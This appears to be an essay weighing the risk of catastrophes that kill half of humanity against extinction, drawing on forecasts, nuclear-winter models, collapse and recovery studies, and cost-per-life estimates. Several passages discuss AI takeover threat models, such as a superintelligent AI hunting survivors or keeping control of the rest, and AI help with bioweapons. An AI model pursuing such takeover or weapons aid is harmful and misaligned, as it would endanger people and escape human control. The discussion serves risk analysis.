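Forecasters put the risk of natural pandemics well below the historical rate. According to Williams, participants most often estimated that pandemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years have occurred at a rate of 0.3–0.35% a year. If that rate continued, there would be a 20–24% chance of another by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance and the experts 8.14%. Their forecasts were lower mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health.

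Williams's figures also give a rough idea of how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of people and a 0.8% chance of one killing more than 10%, a fivefold drop for a tenfold rise in deaths. If the probability kept falling at that rate, the chance of one killing at least half of humanity would be about 0.26%. Excluding extinction itself, that is 25 times the chance of extinction, compared with 79 times at the 10% threshold. The same calculation with the experts' figures makes a pandemic that kills at least half of humanity, but stops short of extinction, only about a quarter as likely as extinction. The extrapolation is crude, and the organisers asked the underlying questions in different ways, but it shows that the comparison with extinction can depend heavily on the choice of a 10% threshold.

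The chance of an engineered pandemic seems to have risen since then. Shulman and Thornley use Metaculus forecasts to derive a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen kills 10% of humanity by 2100, more than nine times the superforecasters' figure from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* examines how large language models (LLMs) could help people make bioweapons. For the study, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

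An epidemic of that size would kill about one person in 80,000, so one can't confidently extrapolate from this forecast to the death of half of humanity. *Risks, Opportunities, and Governance Options*, NTI's report on a 2025 exercise for senior leaders, describes a fictional AI-assisted attack that kills 60 million people, which is still less than 1% of the world's population.

### Why AI may be different

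In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) judged smaller catastrophes much more likely than extinction for every risk he knew of, except possibly advanced AI. His main reason for the possible exception is an argument he quotes from Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People in bunkers or remote places might outlast a nuclear war or a pandemic, but a superintelligent machine that saw survivors as a threat to its goals could search for them.

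On this view, few AI catastrophes that start on a large scale would stop at an intermediate death toll, such as half the population. If people lose the conflict, the number who survive depends on the AI's goals, and distance offers little protection. If people win, they may do so early, before a tenth of humanity has died.

The tournament's sceptics replied that killing the millions of people who live in very remote places would take a lot of resources, and that an AI would gain little from it. This makes a takeover with survivors more plausible, as MacAskill also expects. It doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe that kills half the population more plausible, since a takeover might kill few people or nearly everyone.

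Misuse of AI could cause a partial catastrophe more directly. Beckstead thought one could argue that people are more likely to cause a disaster by deliberately misusing advanced AI than to go extinct after building a powerful system with the wrong values. A terrorist with an AI assistant may want mass death but has no superhuman ability to hunt down survivors, so the result would be more like an ordinary pandemic or war. If most of the danger comes from misuse, the ratio for AI should be closer to the ratios for those hazards.

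Forecasters may also classify the same disaster differently. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, one forecaster may count the resulting disaster as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one. Moving this kind of misuse from one category to the other would change both ratios, even though the danger stayed the same. Williams suggests that some biorisk experts may also have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

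The forecasts vary too much to establish how different AI is from other risks. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people at 57%, with a range from 24% to 88%. The figure was 22% by August 2025 and 30% a month later. Forecasters therefore considered a smaller AI catastrophe less likely than a near-extinction at the end of 2024, but about 3.5 times as likely the following August.

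The tournament's AI forecasts are also old. Participants last updated them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there will be AI that can cheaply replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are more relevant to anyone who expects such AI within a few years. But the organisers didn't ask how the same assumption would change the chance of smaller AI catastrophes, so the ratio between the two risks could have risen or fallen.

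### How far to trust the forecasts

No forecaster has a record of predicting events like these, because no such event has happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by three of the tournament's designers and colleagues, had already warned that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, since feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

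Participants forecasting nuclear war disagreed on how often the relevant event had occurred. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, while most counted no catastrophes. A few applied the rule of three, which says that if something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*. Here the upper limit is 3/77, or 3.9% a year, which adds up to a chance of about 95% by 2100. The record since 1945 therefore rules out almost nothing, and the forecasts depended mostly on judgement.

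The wording of a question can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a test in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction either as a percentage or as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute doubted that experts and superforecasters would be as easily swayed, but nobody had tested them. Shulman and Thornley also mention that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the question. Such errors affect extinction forecasts most, and a tenfold error in those forecasts changes the ratio about tenfold. Members of the public give high estimates when asked for percentages. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports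 medians of 5% in the United States and 15% in China for extinction this century.

The choice of experts probably raised their estimates. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the tournament, eight were graduate students. People who already believe extinction is a serious danger are more likely to study it and to spend months debating it. Superforecasters may lean towards low estimates, because in their usual contests dramatic change rarely happens within two years.

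Under the 10% threshold, a pandemic that killed 11% of humanity (0.9 billion people) and one that killed 90% (7.4 billion) would both count as catastrophes. Surveys could fix this weakness fairly easily by asking forecasters for the probabilities of several death tolls, including half the population. The Oxford respondents gave such probabilities in 2008 for 1 million deaths, 1 billion deaths and extinction.

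## Whether humanity would recover from losing half its population

A forecast of deaths doesn't cover what happens to the survivors, which matters more than the deaths to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If *r*, the chance that humanity never recovers, is 2%, a catastrophe 50 times as likely as extinction threatens the future as much as extinction does. If *r* is close enough to zero, a longtermist can almost ignore the smaller catastrophe.

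*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recovery by whether survivors can keep or regain the abilities that a viable civilisation needs. Recovery in this sense can take centuries and doesn't require recreating today's institutions or technologies.

### An argument for preventing both

Beckstead argued in 2015 that *r* is too large to ignore, in an essay for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He calls events that kill hundreds of millions of people Level 1 events, and those that cause extinction Level 2 events. The death of half of humanity would be an unusually severe Level 1 event. He assumes for the sake of argument that the very long-term future matters more than anything else, and then reasons as follows:

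1. For almost every risk, Level 1 events are much more likely than Level 2 events.
2. After a Level 1 event there is some chance that civilisation would never fully recover, although recovery is significantly more likely than not.
3. Multiplying these probabilities makes the total threat to the long-term future from Level 1 events roughly comparable to the threat from Level 2 events.

If so, even a strict longtermist should work on both. AI is a possible exception, because the first step may fail there.

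Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Beckstead supports it by pointing out that the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries is unprecedented, and that historians don't agree on what caused it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that this progress depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows almost nothing about saplings. If it loses 40% of its branches, or goes without water for 20% longer than ever before, it may not die at once, but the owner can't be confident that it will still become a great redwood.

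This is a good reason not to set *r* at zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing another number. The sapling's owner could reasonably think the chance of lasting damage is 1% or 30%, and those figures have very different consequences for a longtermist.

Beckstead also describes how the damage could last. Science depends on experienced researchers who pass on skills that are hard to write down, on students able to learn them, and on institutions that support both. Many of these people and institutions are concentrated in a few places. If a catastrophe struck those places hardest, progress might stall for decades or return to its pre-industrial pace. During a long stall, survivors could use up the accessible fossil fuels before finding replacements, or die in a second disaster.

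The catastrophe could do lasting damage in other ways even if technology recovered. An authoritarian state might become as powerful as the United States is today, or values hostile to openness and tolerance might take hold permanently. Countries might fight more often and build more dangerous weapons, and people in a violent world might develop superintelligent AI less carefully. Jim Terry, commenting on the essay, suggested that a catastrophic biological attack could lead from Level 1 to Level 2 faster by prompting another country to develop even worse biological weapons, or military AI, for its own defence.

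A catastrophe could also improve humanity's prospects, by frightening people into preparing for worse ones or by delaying dangerous technology until society is wiser. Beckstead doubts that these benefits outweigh the damage, though he admits he hasn't fully justified this judgement. People still cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for preparing for pandemics, for instance, but it did much less to make them aware of the danger of nuclear weapons.

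### Past catastrophes

On the opposing view, any catastrophe short of extinction only delays civilisation. The historian David Christian gave Beckstead some support for this. He thinks industrialisation, meaning broadly learning to use fossil fuels, was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact for most of history, yet in his view they developed along similar lines at different speeds. He warned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability.

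The death tolls that Beckstead collected show how little experience there is to test either view:

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| Influenza of 1918 | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

Civilisation kept progressing after all four, although the Second World War could have ended with a worse political order. The three modern events each killed 5% of humanity or less, so they provide little evidence about whether it would recover from losing half.

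The Black Death is a closer precedent, at least for Europe, where it killed 30–60% of people. Some historians think it left the survivors with up to twice the resources they had before. Labour became scarce and wages rose, and on one account of the Industrial Revolution, high wages later encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines. But the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact. In the nuclear war that Alexandrie and Eden describe, capital falls in proportion to population, so survivors get no such benefit. Medieval Europeans also relied far less on distant suppliers of food, fuel and spare parts than people do now.

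*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the death of 10% of humanity would probably not permanently change humanity's course. The historical record is consistent with that, but it doesn't show whether a modern economy could withstand losing half the population.

### What a power law can add

Shulman and Thornley mention extrapolating from a power law as one way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe larger than any on record. Under a power law, the probability that a disaster kills at least a share *x* of humanity is proportional to *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is 1, a disaster that kills at least half of humanity is one fiftieth as likely as one that kills at least 1%. It is about 1/7 as likely if *α* is 0.5, and about 1/350 as likely if *α* is 1.5.

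If the historical rate holds, the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of people by 2100 is about 22%, and the chance of one that kills at least half of humanity is about 3%, 0.4% or 0.06%, depending on which of the three exponents is used. Too few large events are on record to determine the exponent precisely, and the estimate varies fiftyfold across these three. The lack of a precedent is still weak evidence of safety, because under a power law the worst event so far is not close to the worst that could happen.

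Extrapolating from a power law fitted to past wars and plagues is a poor way to compare the chances of losing half of humanity and losing all of it. With an exponent of 1, a disaster that kills everyone would be half as likely as one that kills at least half, so extinction would be as likely as all outcomes between 50% and 100% combined. Most forecasters would reject that for wars and pandemics, because the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. The curve can't account for this, or for weapons invented since those events. It also doesn't show whether survivors would rebuild.

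### Nuclear winter

Computer models can examine disasters without a precedent. Most of this work concerns nuclear war, and it follows a chain of causes:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. The fires lift soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the land below becomes colder and drier.
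4. Harvests fail, countries stop exporting food, and people starve.

The estimate of over 5 billion deaths comes from a 2022 study by climate, crop and fishery modellers. In the largest war they modelled, between Russia and the United States with its allies, 4,400 nuclear weapons put 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. Calories from the main crops fall by around 90% within three to four years. The explosions kill 360 million people, and another 5.3 billion have no food by the end of the second year. The model used 2010 populations, which totalled 6.7 billion in the countries it covered, so about 85% of people die.

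That is much worse than losing half of humanity. The scenario closest to a 50% loss in the same study is its most destructive war between India and Pakistan, which produces 47 million tons of soot. About 2.7 billion people die, or 40% of the population, nearly all from hunger and most outside the two countries.

How many people starve depends largely on what survivors do after the war. The modellers assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that would otherwise go to livestock. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tons of soot. Other researchers, who assume continued trade and rapid changes in farming, think people could avoid many or even all of the famine deaths. Equal sharing seems very unlikely after a nuclear war, since hundreds of millions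 of people already go hungry even though the world produces more than enough food.

The physical side of the dispute is mostly about soot. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether burning cities would send that much soot so high. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally think they would, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are generally more doubtful. Ross argues that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never retaliated. Ross accepts that this doesn't make their criticisms wrong, but it is a reason to check their work closely.

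The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not settle the matter. Its committee did no modelling, and concluded that each step in the chain adds uncertainty. Fires and human behaviour are among the least understood steps. Modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well collapsed buildings burn. The committee also thought that countries would probably use around half of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use all of them. Its scenario for a large war involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the 5-billion estimate. Halving the number of warheads might not halve the cooling, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra light.

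Newer simulations have mostly added detail about what soot would do. PreventionWeb describes a 2025 study in which Penn State researchers modelled maize harvests at 38,572 places with between 5 million and 165 million tons of soot. They also considered the increase in ultraviolet radiation at ground level, which could damage crops further. The researchers assumed the amounts of soot, so their results can't show how much a real war would produce. In 2026 the University of Exeter announced simulations in which even a small regional war disrupts the climate worldwide for years. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

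The most important feature of nuclear winter for *r* is that it is temporary. In the 2022 model, the effects on the climate last about a decade and are worst in the first few years. Australia and New Zealand suffer much less than most countries. Even if the highest estimates are right, people still alive after ten years could farm again in a climate that was returning to normal.

### Whether collapse would lead to extinction

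Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked whether the survivors of an enormous catastrophe would then die out. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water supply and government, stop working at the same time for more than six months. She considered three cases:

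| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance that collapse leads to extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, from a war that also involves biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

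If half the population died, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse, because the remaining 4 billion people could probably keep critical systems running in at least some regions. Most of the experts she interviewed agreed. Others, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, think that losing half the population or less could cause a collapse, because modern industries depend so heavily on one another. In an experiment that Rodriguez cites, people managed imaginary companies that supplied power to ten cities. Those who let the cities share surplus power were 35 times as likely to lose power in all ten.

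If everything did fail, she estimates that the food and other supplies left behind would support billions of people for only several months to a year. She expects hunger and fighting to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. The remaining supplies might then last a year to a decade or more, while people learned to farm, fish and hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers, and many of them know how to grow food without modern systems.

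If a pandemic killed half of humanity and a collapse followed, around 99% of people would die in total. Even a 10% chance of such a collapse would raise the expected death toll from 50% of humanity to about 55%, and lower the break-even ratio at *M* = 0 from 2 to about 1.8. People who care only about the present generation therefore also have a reason to worry about collapse.

Extinction would require every group of survivors to die out. Suppose the 4 billion survivors form 400 groups of 10 million, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or less than 2%. That 99% figure is far too pessimistic for a group larger than any American city, which is why Rodriguez is so confident about this case.

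The weak point, as she acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, such as a new pathogen that reached them all, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Droughts, storms and local wars wouldn't kill every group, and survivors who rarely travel would spread disease slowly, but an intelligent enemy might kill them all.

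The second case is close to the worst nuclear winters. Rodriguez reports that temperatures might fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5–10°C in the Southern, where some farming would still be possible. Fallout from today's arsenals could, by a rough calculation, be lethal across up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. It would kill many people but leave most places habitable.

With only 800,000 survivors, small groups would need to find one another, since a population needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people to stay genetically healthy. She thinks most groups would manage this. Her best guess is that the chance of extinction exceeds 50% only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave at least 50,000 times as many survivors as that.

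Rodriguez spent only an hour or two on several of these questions, including how survivors would fight, and presents her work as a first step. Her work supports a very low estimate of the chance that losing half of humanity would lead directly to extinction. But *r* also includes the chance that humanity survives without recovering, or recovers and builds a much worse world.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

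Jehn (2024) notes that recovery time depends on how complex the society was to begin with, how much of that complexity it loses, and how much of the loss it needs to regain. If several countries kept their factories and universities after a pandemic, they might need only decades to recover. Recovery would be hardest if people returned to hunting and gathering and had to go through both the agricultural and industrial revolutions again.

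Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022) examines whether survivors of a collapse could redevelop agriculture and industry. People in several parts of the world began farming independently after the last ice age, so survivors could probably do it again. Industrialisation is harder to judge, because it happened once, in Britain, and then spread too quickly for anyone to learn whether other societies would have managed it alone. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close. Survivors would have fewer easily accessible fuels and minerals than their ancestors, but they would have books, tools, scrap metal and the knowledge that industry is possible.

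Rodriguez's best guess is that rebuilding would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Assuming that natural disasters have a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year, she estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would survive long enough to regain its technology.

These figures probably overstate the chance of recovery. They are based on the assumption that survivors will eventually rebuild unless a natural disaster kills them first, which excludes the possibility that scientific culture never returns. Rodriguez published the work as an old draft and warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she had come to consider permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

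Recovering once may not be enough either. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates societies over 1,000 years, and some collapse and recover up to eight times. This happens most often when they use up resources quickly and regain only a small fraction after each collapse. Societies that use resources slowly and regain more can avoid collapse altogether. If each collapse had a 2% chance of being permanent, a society that faced eight would have about a 15% chance of never recovering. The simulations are too abstract to give a real-world probability, but they show why a low *r* for one catastrophe could understate the danger if that catastrophe made others more likely.

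### How large *r* might be

Few people have estimated *r* directly. Ord has, giving a 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, also give two estimates of the share of humanity's long-term potential that such a war would destroy. They suggest that survivors might never recover because accessible fuels are gone, the climate is less stable or trauma has permanently destroyed trust.

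Anders Sandberg's range is 5–10%. The other, which draws partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, is 1–90%. The middle of that range is about 9%, but the break-even ratio depends on the average, which the small chance of a very large loss raises to roughly 20%. David Denkenberger and some of his co-authors work on food supplies for such disasters, and high values of *r* make that work look more valuable. They therefore have some stake in a high estimate, although two of the four authors have also published on AI safety.

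The same paper considers a sudden 10% fall in global food production, which by one estimate would kill 500 million people. Sandberg puts the loss of long-term potential at 0.001–0.1%, and the survey-based range is 0.03–40%. The two ranges differ much more than they do for nuclear war, so for disasters that would kill less than half of humanity, even the order of magnitude of *r* is in dispute.

For a full-scale nuclear war, 2–10% is a reasonable range, though the true figure could be much higher. This range implies a break-even ratio of at most 10 to 50, even for someone who places enormous value on the future. For a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure intact, the chance of never regaining technology is probably below 1%, because Rodriguez's 0.01–3% applies only if civilisation collapses completely, which she thinks unlikely. Lasting damage to values and institutions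 would add to that risk and could matter more, but nobody has good evidence about its size.

Whether these values are high enough to change a longtermist's priorities depends on the hazard. The superforecasters' figures from 2022 imply these thresholds when *M* is very large:

| Hazard | Likelihood of smaller catastrophes relative to extinction | Value of *r* at which they matter equally |
|---|---|---|
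| Natural pandemic | 555 times | 0.2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 79 times | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 53 times | 1.9% |
| AI | 4.6 times | 22% |

These forecasts use the 10% threshold, so the average *r* for the catastrophes they cover is probably lower than for the death of half of humanity. Even so, Beckstead's conclusion looks plausible for nuclear war and natural pandemics. For engineered pandemics, its plausibility depends on whose forecasts one accepts, because the biorisk experts' ratio of 2 raises the threshold to 50%.

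AI has the highest threshold on the superforecasters' figures, which fits the exception he made for it. But estimates of *r* from wars and famines may not apply to AI. If people used AI to start an ordinary war, the survivors would be about as likely to rebuild as after any other war. If an AI system killed half of humanity and kept control of the rest, *r* could be close to 100%, because the survivors would not be free to rebuild.

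## Estimates of cost per life saved

Whether survivors would rebuild matters only to people who place some value on later generations. If only people now alive count, *M* is zero, and a funder comparing extinction with a smaller catastrophe needs to know how many of those people each dollar would save. The funder can use the same figure to compare preventing either catastrophe with giving to ordinary charities, some of which save lives quite cheaply.

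Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* gives a simple version of this calculation. With about 7 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimated at the time that good global health programmes saved a life for about $4,500, so saving 7,000 people that way would cost roughly $30 million. With today's 8.2 billion people and the same cost per life, the figures are 8,200 lives and $37 million. An equal cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity would save half as many lives in expectation.

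If such a reduction cost more than $30 million, someone who counts only present people should refuse to fund it, while a longtermist might gladly pay. Alexander doubted that this would come up in practice, arguing that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities and that $30 million could probably achieve a much larger reduction.

Eli Lifland thought Alexander's scenario could easily come up. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk equals paying $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. A fund proposed around that time aimed to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for the same reduction, so Alexander's price is only three times the top of its range, well within the error of any such estimate. Lifland also rejected the point about small probabilities, since some actions, such as a day's work by an average AI safety researcher, must have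 tiny effects.

### Lifland's figures from 2022

Lifland went on to estimate the cost of saving a present life from several hazards, using this formula:

cost per life = money spent / (deaths in the catastrophe × its probability × the proportion of that probability removed)

| Cause | Money spent | Effect | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion | removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people | 8 million | $375 |
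| Biological risk | about $2.5 billion | removes 1% of a 3% risk to 8 billion people | 2.4 million | about $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion | removes 1% of a 40% risk to 5 billion people | 20 million | $1,250 |
| Global health | | | | $4,500 |

The AI row is based on a guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and interpreted the reduction as 1% of Ord's 10% risk, or 0.1 percentage points. If 80,000 Hours meant a whole percentage point, the cost would be $37.50 per life.

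For biological risk, Lifland began with a paper that estimated a cost of $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk, or about $104,000 per life. The paper called this estimate conservative. He guessed that the true cost was 10 to 100 times lower and used the 100-fold reduction, partly because work against the worst pandemics also prevents smaller ones.

He knew of no estimate for nuclear war, so he assumed that its risk was as tractable as biological risk. But he didn't apply the assumption consistently. He used $25 billion as the price of removing 1% of the nuclear risk, while his $1,000 figure for biology implies a price of about $2.5 billion. At equal prices, preventing nuclear war saves about eight times as many present lives per dollar:

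| Hazard | Lives saved by removing 1% of the risk | Cost per life at $25 billion | Cost per life at $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk (3%, 8 billion deaths) | 2.4 million | $10,400 | $1,040 |
| Nuclear war (40%, 5 billion deaths) | 20 million | $1,250 | $125 |
| Full-scale nuclear war (5%, 5 billion deaths) | 2.5 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |

With the correction, nuclear war has the lowest cost per life saved in his list, at $125 against $375 for AI. Someone who counts only present people would then rank nuclear war, a catastrophe with billions of survivors, ahead of AI, the main extinction risk.

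This result is fragile, as the last row shows. Lifland took his 40% from a range of 10–85% for nuclear war of any kind, but his 5 billion deaths come from an estimate for a full-scale war. With Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war, the advantage over biological risk almost disappears, and AI is again the cheapest. Rodriguez's estimate of the chance of war between Russia and the United States, about 32% over a century, would restore most of the advantage, though not every such war would be full-scale.

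The AI figure has a similar weakness, because Ord's 10% is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which some people might survive. MacAskill suggests that humanity may have an 80% chance of surviving an AI takeover. If so, only a fifth of those catastrophes would be extinctions, and if the others killed few people, the cost per life saved would rise from $375 to nearly $1,900.

Lifland considered all of these estimates rough enough that differences of 10 to 100 times fell within their error. He therefore concluded only that, for someone who ignores future people, work on existential risks looks about as cost-effective as work on smaller catastrophes or global health, which is why he doubted the simplified pitch. He also estimated that animal welfare work could save the equivalent of a human life for $450. That estimate depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's,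 and commenters proposed values that would make the figure far lower.

Someone choosing a career can compare the lives they would save through direct work with the cost of saving as many through donations. On the earlier illustrative figures, one of 10,000 people working to prevent extinction saves 820 lives in expectation. Saving as many through global health would cost about $3.7 million, or $92,000 a year for 40 years. One of 10,000 people working against the half-population catastrophe saves 4,100 lives in expectation, which would cost about $18 million. Few people can donate that much. Replying to a commenter who preferred earning money to donate, Nanda said that it is hard to turn money into useful research on these risks, so a person able to do the research may achieve more by doing it.

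### Diminishing returns

Lifland's estimates apply only while cheap opportunities remain, and later donations may achieve much less. One commenter guessed that the world might now reduce existential risk by one percentage point for $10 billion, but that the next point might cost more than $100 billion. With a population of 8.2 billion, that is about $120 per life for the first point and more than $1,200 for the second.

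In a simple model, each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, so the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. If the cost of saving a life by working on AI was $375 when total spending was $3 billion, it would be $3,750 at $30 billion and reach GiveWell's $4,500 at $36 billion. A funder who expects that much spending over the coming decades, and who cares only about present people, might do better to buy malaria nets.

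Nobody knows whether returns fall this quickly. Lifland suggested that early work on AI safety might not offer many cheap opportunities, because researchers still had no settled methods. A commenter agreed but guessed that returns diminish roughly as in this model, perhaps after increasing slightly over the first $100 million. Luke Muehlhauser thought the risk from AI was substantially less tractable than 80,000 Hours had guessed. If it were ten times less tractable, the cost would be $3,750 per life before returns diminished.

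Diminishing returns can also change which catastrophe to work on. When donors spend heavily on reducing one risk and neglect another, work on the neglected risk becomes more cost-effective, even if it was less so at the start. Ord has reported a collapse in funding for arms control work, which should make the next dollar there more valuable, provided that someone has a workable project.

### When the catastrophe comes

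A further problem with counting only people now alive is that they will gradually die of other causes. Preventing a catastrophe in 2090 would mostly save people who haven't been born yet, and who would therefore be left out of the count.

Lewis's estimate that people have 32.5 years left on average gives a convenient way to adjust for this. If nearly everyone now alive will be dead in 100 years, the average proportion of them alive over the century is 32.5 / 100, or about a third. A catastrophe that is equally likely in every year of the century would therefore kill about a third as many of them as one that struck today. The cost per present life roughly triples:

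| Cause | Lifland's figure | Adjusted for a risk spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $375 | $1,150 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | $3,100 |
| Nuclear war, as Lifland calculated it | $1,250 | $3,850 |
| Global health | $4,500 | $4,500 |

The victims would also be older and have fewer years left to live. If remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 65 years, the cost per year of life saved rises nearly fivefold.

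Timing therefore matters a lot on this view. If all the risk from AI falls within the next 20 years, an average of about 85% of people alive today will still be living when the catastrophe happens, and the cost per life saved rises only from $375 to about $440. The risk of nuclear war will last as long as the weapons do, so less of the benefit of reducing it over a century goes to people alive today. This favours work on AI and other near-term dangers.

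Few people hold a view this strict. Someone who counts everybody alive when the catastrophe strikes, but not the later generations it would prevent from being born, does not need to make the adjustment. The strict view also has odd consequences for animal welfare. Chickens raised for meat live about 40 days, so a reform that takes several years would help no chicken alive when the campaign began.

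### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the rules the United States already applies to road safety and pollution would justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. They begin with Ord's risk estimates for the next 100 years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in each decade, that is 1.85% per decade.

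They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and fewer than 9 billion will be alive for most of the coming decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else first, which lowers the chance to roughly 1%. They estimate that this is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

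The 17% is probably too high for this purpose, since they count every existential catastrophe from AI as killing at least 5 billion people. If a fifth of them did, the total would fall to about 10%. This weakens their argument less than one might expect, because the benefit depends on how much the programme lowers the risk, not on how high the risk was.

They propose a package of measures for the next decade at a cost of under $400 billion, including:

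- vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment and safer laboratories;
- a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens;
- arms control and rules that keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons;
- research on AI safety and governance.

They estimate that the whole package would cost about $320 billion, nearly 94% of it for biological risks. Nuclear war and AI get $10 billion each, although AI accounts for more than half of the total risk they count. The result for the whole package is therefore weak evidence of how cost-effective spending on AI alone would be.

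Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would reduce the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which they consider a cautious figure. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They don't derive the figure from the individual measures.

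The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. Americans' own choices imply that they would pay at least $7 million to save one life through small reductions in many people's risks, so the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the country pays at once but benefits only after ten years, a discount of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
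5. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, whose share is worth $517 billion.

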